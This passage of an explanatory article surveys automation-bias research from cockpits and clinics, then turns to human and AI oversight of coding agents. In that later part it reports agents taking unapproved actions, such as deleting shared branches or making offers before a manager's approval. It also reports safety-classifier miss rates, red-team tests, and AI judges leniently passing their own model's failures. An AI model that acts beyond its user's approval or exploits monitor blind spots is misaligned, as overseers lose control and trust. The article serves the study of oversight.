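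Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors. Running the same model three times did not turn up additional errors, but different models often caught different ones. Even so, the models missed some of the same errors. If the misses of the 11 systems and settings in Litvak's results had been unrelated, an error would have had about a 1 in 6,500 chance of getting past all of them, but seven of the 100 did.

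All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the preregistration information (the authors' plans, publicly recorded before the study) and a statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions, and none of the systems flagged the omission. Without these details, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

A kernel is much better than an AI reviewer at catching omissions of logic. If a proof leaves out a necessary step, the next step doesn't follow and the kernel rejects it. Axiom's work exposed missing hypotheses, among other errors, for much the same reason. An AI reviewer has no complete set of rules for what a psychology paper must contain, and a paper can read well even when it lacks a sentence it should include.

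Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and caught about seven planted errors in each paper. Some of the other comments may have been correct, because the original papers had flaws of their own. But an author would have to read all of them to find out which were, and might start dismissing them the way doctors dismiss drug alerts. Litvak used another AI model to match comments to the planted errors and checked only some of its results, so the scores are approximate.

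An editor who uses these systems should therefore not treat a lack of comments as evidence that nothing is missing. A list of required information would help the reviewer find omissions, because it could be checked item by item. Comparing the paper with a record made before the study began, such as a clinical trial's public registration, would also help.

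## Pilots and doctors who follow a mistaken computer

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the computer didn't flag it, as when an author takes an AI reviewer's lack of comments as proof that nothing is missing. They make a commission error when they follow the computer's wrong advice. Psychologists measured both in flight simulators in the 1990s, with computers much simpler than today's AI systems.

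### Monitoring an automatic monitor

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

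After about 20 minutes, people using the constant routine were much worse at catching its failures than people using the changeable one. A routine that keeps changing probably gives people a reason to go on checking it.

When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was, so boredom doesn't explain the difference. They did badly when they also had to steer and manage the fuel, apparently because they focused on the tasks that weren't automated. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, also treats attention as central, and reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

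### The same events with and without an aid

In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of people doing cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the experiment. Eighty students used a basic flight simulator. Half had only the instruments, and the other half also had an aid that prompted them to act. The researchers told all the students that the instruments were 100% reliable, and told those with the aid that it was highly reliable but not infallible.

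Sometimes the aid gave no prompt when the instruments showed an event that called for action. Students with the aid missed 41% of these events, compared with 3% for students without it. At other times the aid prompted an action that the instruments contradicted, and students followed the false prompt about 65% of the time.

These students had a better source in front of them and knew it was better, so their errors are hard to excuse as reasonable trust.

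The aid did help when it worked. On events where it made no error, students with the aid were 88.7% accurate and those without it 83.7%, according to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it fails. If it gives no prompt in a share q of events, its users lose 38 percentage points of accuracy on those events and gain 5 on the others. They do better overall if

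5 × (1 − q) > 38 × q

which is true when q is below about 12%. This calculation leaves out false prompts and treats all errors as equally serious, although one missed engine fire could outweigh many small gains.

Experienced pilots made commission errors too. Before simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, researchers reminded pilots that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire. During the flights, the warning display falsely reported a fire, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to keep the engine running.

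### Second pilots, training and accountability

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's errors. In a follow-up published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the computer did not report and to follow its false directions.

If two people each missed 41% of events independently, only about 17% would get past both of them. But two people who rely on the same computer tend to miss the same events.

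The researchers also trained some participants to recognise automation bias and the errors it causes, which reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This is possibly because a false prompt gives people a moment to remember their training, whereas omission errors happen when there is no prompt. The 2010 review's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias therefore seems too strong for commission errors.

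Holding people accountable for their decisions has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of highly computerised aircraft and found that imposing accountability did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this link only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer errors when held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

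Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to falsely remember seeing signs they had expected. A pilot who remembers confirming a fire on other instruments has no reason to suspect an error, and an investigator who relies on the pilot's account may miss it too.

### Why people defer to a computer

Skitka and her colleagues proposed several causes. Checking instruments takes work, and most people take "the road of least cognitive effort" when a computer seems to be doing the job. People also tend to treat computers as authorities because they think computers are smarter than they are. They may try less hard when they share responsibility with a computer, just as people clap and cheer less loudly in a group than alone. Aviation Today adds that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt their own understanding before they doubt the machine.

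Saved effort is a good explanation for omission errors, and it fits the finding that people monitored automation well when they had nothing else to do. It is less convincing when someone has already seen the contrary evidence. *Accountability and Automation Bias* attributed omission errors to reduced vigilance, and commission errors partly to people not considering other information and partly to their believing that the aid had better judgement.

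This deference may not be specific to machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice but believed it came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A hospital that replaced an AI adviser with a confident consultant might therefore see similar errors.

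### Wrong advice about mammograms

In the best-known medical experiment on automation bias, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

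| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after correct advice | Correct ratings after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the advice was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to resist it, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

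These figures probably exaggerate the harm in ordinary practice. Thirty per cent of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than Sánchez considers typical of systems in clinical use, and the radiologists knew no patient would suffer. The table also compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. Correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column, in which case the drop overstates the harm done by wrong ones.

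Sánchez also describes an experiment on omission errors that did include unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the typical reader found 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The group was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. But the drop suggests that readers took a missing mark as evidence that there was nothing to find, as the students had done in the simulator.

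### Doctors using an AI system that got worse

The radiologists' adviser was wrong at a steady rate after its first ten cases. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, instead tested what happens when a system begins well and then breaks down. Their participants, 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system that had supposedly been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

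The researchers had edited the advice so that it was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was badly wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They resisted some of the bad advice, since anyone who followed it every time would have scored zero in the last block. But after the experiment, only six people (12.5%) reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed the decline.

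Disagreements between doctor and machine should have been a clue. Suppose a doctor working alone classifies 75% of recordings correctly, and the doctor's errors are unrelated to the AI's. With only two possible answers, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. If the AI is right 90% of the time, that happens in

0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 30%

of cases. If the AI is always wrong, they disagree in 75%. Over ten recordings, the expected number of disagreements rises from three to seven or eight.

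But a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong. Half of the participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, so the researchers could track their unaided accuracy. As the AI got worse, that accuracy did not decline significantly, but the participants' confidence in their own answers did, and it fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants questioned their own judgement because they had heard that the AI was 96% accurate. This resembles the self-doubt that Aviation Today suspected in pilots.

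The experiment can't show how often doctors would notice a real malfunction. The AI got worse quickly and always in the same order, and the mismatched pictures make the last block hard to interpret. Doctors in a clinic would have the rest of the patient's record to compare with the advice, but they would be busier, and a real system might fail more subtly.

Hospitals can detect such failures more easily than individual doctors can, because they can combine many cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone tested it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't easily work out either figure. Sánchez proposes that hospitals monitor how often clinicians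 disagree with a system or override it, though nobody has yet shown that this works as a safety check.

### Tumour estimates under time pressure

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied how time pressure affects reliance on AI. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with estimates from a real AI program. In each round, half the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

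The AI improved their estimates overall. Without a time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, and with a time limit it fell from 15.3 to 12.2.

To measure automation bias, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum a sample needs for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert's estimate was on the correct side of the threshold without the AI but moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In another 29, correct advice moved an expert's estimate from the wrong side to the correct one. By this measure, the AI's advice led to slightly more harmful changes than helpful ones, even though it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average.

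The 7% figure is hard to compare with the much larger drops among the radiologists because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. Some of the changes may also have been unrelated to the AI, since an expert who judges a borderline image twice may give 24% one day and 27% two weeks later.

Harmful changes were equally common with and without time pressure, at 19 of 280 assessments each. But the average error in these cases was 27.8 percentage points under pressure and 19.4 without it. The experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight when hurried. If an expert's final answer is a weighted average,

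final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate

then w was roughly 0.41 without a time limit and 0.48 with one. Suppose an expert correctly thinks that 20% of the cells are tumour cells, but the AI's estimate is 60%. The final estimate is about 36% without time pressure and 39% with it. Both are on the wrong side of the threshold, so each counts as one harmful change, but the second is further from the truth.

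In this example the error grows by only about three points, but in the experiment it grew by more than eight. The extra weight may therefore explain only part of the difference, and the rest could be chance, since each condition had just 19 cases.

Giving advice nearly half the weight isn't necessarily a bias, because averaging one's own estimate with that of an equally good, independent adviser is a sensible way to reduce error. This weighting becomes a problem when people can't tell which estimates to discount. The pathologists gave poor AI estimates less weight than good ones but did not ignore them.

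More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. The pathologists had only one task to do, so competing work can't be the only cause of overreliance.

### Deciding first, explanations and warnings

In cognitive forcing, people commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's, to make the human check more independent. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that several kinds of forcing design reduced overreliance on AI more than simple explanations did, but that people liked the most effective designs least.

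Some participants in Schlicker's experiment answered before seeing the AI's advice, a technique called cognitive forcing. It did not improve their final accuracy overall. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Scores varied widely between people and each block had only ten recordings, so this is weak evidence that forcing reduces accuracy. But answering first did not protect participants from wrong advice, because they could still abandon a correct answer after seeing it.

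A hospital could preserve the value of the doctor's first answer by recording it and, when the AI's answer differs, sending both to another doctor without revealing which came from the AI. This would be expensive, because at the rates in the earlier example, three cases in ten would need another opinion even if the AI was right 90% of the time.

A second remedy is to have the system explain its advice. Studies disagree on whether this helps, and some have found that explanations increase overreliance. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly affect how well people and AI performed together. Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations for the same prediction.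 A doctor may find such an explanation persuasive without learning whether the advice is right.

The form of a computer's advice may affect how easily a doctor can check it. If a program marks a spot on a mammogram, a radiologist can look at the spot. If it proposes a diagnosis for a complicated case, checking it may take almost as much thought as making the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI has helped more with finding abnormalities than with open-ended diagnosis, but no trial has tested this explanation directly.

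Warnings are cheaper than either remedy. Vicente and Matute tested them in three experiments. Students and online volunteers diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or more light cells. An AI system gave them correct advice on 50 of 60 samples and wrong advice on the other ten, which all had the same mixture of cells.

In the first experiment, the researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third nothing about its accuracy. In the other two experiments, the warning was a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make errors. The table gives the share of the ten misleading samples that people got wrong.

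| | With a warning | Without a warning | Without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment ("20% wrong") | 13% | 29% | not tested |
| Second experiment (general warning) | 17% | 30% | not tested |
| Third experiment (general warning) | 32% | 35% | 4% |

People told that the AI was 80% correct made errors on 20% of these samples. That rate was between those of the other two groups in the first experiment, and its difference from the "20% wrong" group's rate was not statistically significant.

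The third experiment largely repeated the second with new participants, but the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. It may have helped after the researchers switched the AI off. People who had not received the warning still made the AI's characteristic error on 24% of such samples, compared with 15% for people who had received it and 6% for people who had never used the AI.

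More than 80% of the people who used the AI in the third experiment said they had noticed errors in its advice. On average, these people estimated that it was wrong about 20% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. But they could know roughly how often the AI was wrong without knowing which advice was wrong, and they still got about a third of the misleading samples wrong, in a task that people without the AI found easy.

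Longer training doesn't guarantee protection either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also lose accuracy by trusting a tool too little. In the first block of Schlicker's experiment, the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants 81%, so they would have done better by accepting all its advice. The pathologists were often reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their own estimates, whether or not the suggestions were right.

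In a trial by Goh and colleagues, fifty doctors worked through complex written cases, some with access to OpenAI's GPT-4. Those with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional sources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, which suggests that the doctors may have missed much of the help it could have given. They may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked the wrong questions, but the researchers did not test these explanations.

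A remedy for overreliance can do harm if it makes people distrust everything. The "20% wrong" message did not lead Vicente and Matute's participants to reject correct advice more often, but their task was simple enough for people to see when the AI was right. The result might be different for a harder task.

When a tool is mostly right and easy to check, it can improve results despite automation bias. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, and cut the reading work by 44%. Between screening rounds, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate with AI should have been higher if radiologists had been overlooking many cancers that the AI did not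 mark.

In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, a program that marked possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. The trial didn't measure deaths from cancer, and good results with a tool don't rule out a loss of skill without it. But large trials with real patients are better evidence of a tool's overall effect than experiments that deliberately include many errors, which are more useful for studying what happens when the tool fails.

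### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name in Article 14, which covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include many systems used in medicine, hiring and policing. Most of the article's duties fall on providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

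In particular, the provider must enable the people overseeing the system to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and detect when it malfunctions
- remain aware of a possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system safely, for example with a stop button

Article 26 separately requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

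Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, though there are exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. The experiment with two-person crews suggests that separate checks are important, because two officers who look at the same suggested match together may make the same error.

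Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address the design and context that cause automation bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, for example, but a hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour. They also expect a duty to make people aware of a bias to be hard to enforce, and ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people use AI.

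The experiments support doubts that awareness prevents automation bias. The pilots who shut down an engine knew that one message was not enough reason to do so, and most of Vicente and Matute's participants knew that the AI made errors. Even if a provider made users fully aware of automation bias, they could still be nearly as likely to follow wrong advice.

Regulators could instead require tests of people and the system working together, including cases where the system is wrong. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if people with the AI do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people without it. Their participants did no better than the AI alone when it was working well, and did worse than people without it once it began to fail.

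## Approving the actions of AI coding agents

The pilots and doctors in these experiments took advice from a computer and then acted themselves, whereas a person using an AI coding agent only approves the computer's actions. The user types a request such as "fix this bug", and the agent edits files and runs commands on the user's computer until it has finished. Some commands can do lasting damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Reviewing the finished code may not reveal such damage because, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out, actions such as running a command or reading a password may never appear in a code change.

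Permission prompts let the user stop such a command before it runs. The agent displays the command and waits for the user to approve or reject it. Nothing runs if the user does nothing, so a prompt works like the warning horn in a train cab. It also has the same weakness, because people can get into the habit of approving commands without reading them.

Claude Code, a coding agent sold by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for permission by default. Users accepted 93% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure had risen to 97%. It also reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that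 skips the prompts.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that a classifier would take over most of these decisions. The classifier is a program that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. The change took effect on 14 August for new sessions on individual and team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

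### How the classifier decides

Claude Code allows some actions without consulting the classifier, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, where the user can review the changes. The classifier examines most other actions. It is also a Claude model, but it runs separately from the agent. It sees the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something. Independent double checks in hospitals also depend on keeping the checker separate from the person whose work is being checked.

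The classifier has to catch actions like one in Anthropic's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it began deleting branches (separate versions of the code) from a shared server. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. In the terms used earlier, this was a mistake rather than a slip.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at greater length, but only about actions the first has flagged. Adding the second stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions that the classifier missed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

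The classifier's 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

A false alarm usually does little harm, because when the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to ordinary permission prompts.

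In its first article, written while prompts were still the default, Anthropic called the classifier "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. It later ran an experiment to try to find out how many people do this.

### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The classifier then judged the same commands.

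| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89.0%. If a block by either had been enough, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 76 percentage points more than the testers stopped alone, but only 0.6 more than the classifier did.

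The testers added so little to the classifier's detection mainly because they rejected so few commands of any kind. Shared blind spots explain little of it, since the correlation between the two checks' misses (φ in the formula for two checks) is only about 0.09. If the misses had been uncorrelated, the testers would have rejected about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, instead of 6, and joint detection would have been 90.5%. A person who caught half of those 116 commands would have raised detection to 94.5%.

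Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline similar to the vigilance decrement. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who click through prompts fastest may also be the most likely to reach the fiftieth, which would exaggerate the decline.

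There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the gap. Anthropic sells Claude Code and has an interest in fewer interruptions. It reports that, among business customers that adopted auto mode, people using the mode submit about 25% more code changes. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have read less carefully than someone whose files were at risk. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. More testers might have missed a subtler command.

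The experiment also measured only detection, so a useless classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The earlier false-alarm rate of 0.4% suggests that this classifier is far from blocking everything, but that figure comes from a different test and an earlier version.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using another AI model to grade the harm. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment, but users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

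Outside testers provide a partial check on Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with malicious actions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These actions were more malicious than anything Claude would normally do, so neither figure is an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

### When an AI model helps the reviewer

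If people approve too readily on their own, an AI model might help them judge. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied this with 3,957 questions, many typical of the decisions people make when overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model is lying. They collected 35,613 answers from 416 people. For each question, they took the most common answer among three people as the human verdict.

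Without help, the human verdict was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. People and models often failed on different questions. The correlation between their errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Anyone who could always tell whether to trust the people or Sonnet would have been right 78.0% of the time. A human reviewer can therefore catch some errors that a second model might miss.

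In one form of help, Sonnet suggested up to three answers, each with a short reason. On questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, people's accuracy was 36.7% without this help and 20.6% with it. On questions that Sonnet got right, their accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with the help.

These changes nearly cancel out. Out of 1,000 questions, Sonnet gets about 347 wrong. People answer 127 of those correctly without help and 71 with help. On the other 653, help raises the number of correct human answers from 498 to 546. The total goes from 625 to 617, so a company that tracked only overall accuracy would see almost no change. But the main reason to have reviewers is to correct the model's errors, and they would be correcting 44% fewer of them.

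In the other form of help, Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in its high-confidence answers. People's overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 64.5%, but their accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. People judged detailed plans that were unsafe correctly 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with the divided task.

The comparison was observational, so it can't show that the help caused the drop. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and had no record of assigning people at random, so those who received help may have differed from those who didn't. Still, the result resembles the experiment in which breast-screening readers found fewer of the cancers that an AI system had failed to mark.

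Offering alternatives did not seem to protect people from Sonnet's mistakes. On questions about lying, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which answer was ranked top, so they can't simply have been deferring to the ranking. Perhaps the wrong answer also seemed more plausible to them.

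Shi and colleagues also tested rules for software to choose between the human's answer and the model's, such as comparing how confident each was. Across 260 combinations of data and methods, even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse on average than always using the more accurate of the two sources. People and models had complementary strengths, but the software couldn't reliably pick the better answer.

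### Hidden defects in code that passes its tests

A permission prompt takes a moment to read, but checking an agent's finished code can take much longer. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. The researchers had warned everyone that these tests covered only basic functions.

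In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. The other 43 attempts failed at different stages:

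| What went wrong | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Only six of the failures came from doing no extra checking. The most common problem was checking without asking what specific things might be wrong. Telling people to check more would probably have led to more of the same general checks.

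In 34 of the 43 failures, they also rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Beginners are the least able to check code, which is a problem if they rely on agents to produce software they couldn't write themselves.

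A visible failure may make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the difference is suggestive at best, but it fits the earlier flight simulations, in which people monitored an automatic routine better when its reliability kept changing.

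The tasks were short, and the researchers had planted the defects. Some defects were much harder to find than others, with success ranging from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate of 28 in 71 depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The stages at which people failed are more likely to carry over to real work than the rate.

### Whether an AI model can check itself

Some participants asked the agent to test its own code. This saves effort, but it works only if the agent can catch its own errors.

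Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the answer the model was still writing. One error was as simple as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. A model that corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own answer must know how to fix it.

Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own answer ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

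A model that corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of those in its own answers has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 models was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, which suggests that the models could correct their own errors but usually didn't start to. Tsui attributes this to their training examples, which contain very few cases of writers fixing their own errors.

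Those 14 were not reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so the finding applies less to current agents. The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors and isn't an estimate of how often models overlook errors in ordinary use. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models may not have known how to fix many of the rest.

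Correcting an answer while writing it is different from judging a finished action. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate code they had written and actions they had taken. The models did this either immediately afterward in the same conversation or in a new conversation where they were shown the same work.

Models judged their own code more leniently in the conversation where they wrote it than in a new one. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve insecure code. Another test measured the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen piece of working code above a randomly chosen faulty one. The chance was 99% in a new conversation, 92% when the model rated its code in a follow-up, and 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single response.

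The bias came from having the work earlier in the same conversation. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code did not make it noticeably more lenient. More room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. This doesn't contradict Tsui's result, because a model can be good at fixing an error midway and still judge its finished work too generously.

The bias was much weaker when models rated code by other models or by people. A company that tests a self-checking agent on ready-made examples may therefore overestimate how well it will check its own work. Khullar and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025 and fairly simple tasks, so the size of the effect may differ in current agents. In any case, the remedy only requires a developer to move the check to a new conversation.

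### Judges that share the agent's standards

A new conversation doesn't help if the model has the wrong idea of what good work is. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed AI agents in simulated companies for a working day. Each task came with a list of things the agent had to do or avoid, and the agent failed if it got any of them wrong. Five models then read records of 446 of these workdays and judged whether the agent had handled the day well. They weren't shown the lists or told which model had done the work.

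| Judge | Share of failed workdays it caught | Change when the agent was the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Astra 6.2 (OpenAI) | 69% | −33 points |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 38% | −4 points, not a clear difference |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 30% | −25 points |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 30% | −24 points |
| Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 22% | +7 points, not a clear difference |

The last column adjusts for how well the other judges did on the same workdays, so it doesn't just reflect that some models' failures are harder to spot. Three of the five judges caught 24 to 33 points fewer of their own model's failures. The two Anthropic models showed no clear favouritism but missed most failures, whichever model had made them, so choosing a judge that isn't biased towards its own model doesn't guarantee a good one.

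The judges' reasons help explain why they missed failures. In one task, an agent offered an advertiser a replacement time slot before the sales manager had approved it. This happened on two workdays, which the judges reviewed 30 times in total and approved every time. In 19 of those reviews, they described the offer and endorsed it. Across the requirements that human reviewers had consistently rated as fair, judges who passed a failed workday endorsed the violation in 39% of cases, did not mention it in 47%, and recognised the problem but passed the workday anyway in 14%.

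A judge that endorses the act is in the same position as a person who rereads work based on a wrong belief.

Written requirements made a large difference. Barres and colleagues gave the lists to a DeepSeek model and Astra 6.2 and had them grade 60 other workdays. The two models agreed 98.9% of the time on whether the agent had passed, and the DeepSeek model showed no detectable leniency towards an agent that ran on the same model. People had decided what the lists should contain, so the judges no longer had to set the standard themselves.

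Claude Code's classifier has some of these protections. It runs separately from the agent, doesn't read the agent's explanations and follows written rules about what to block. But the rules can't list everything a particular user would agree to, so the classifier still has to infer it. Most of the misses Anthropic examined happened because it inferred wrongly. Since the agent and the classifier are both Claude models, they may sometimes misread a request in the same way, though Anthropic's figures don't show how often.

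### Asking the user about fewer things

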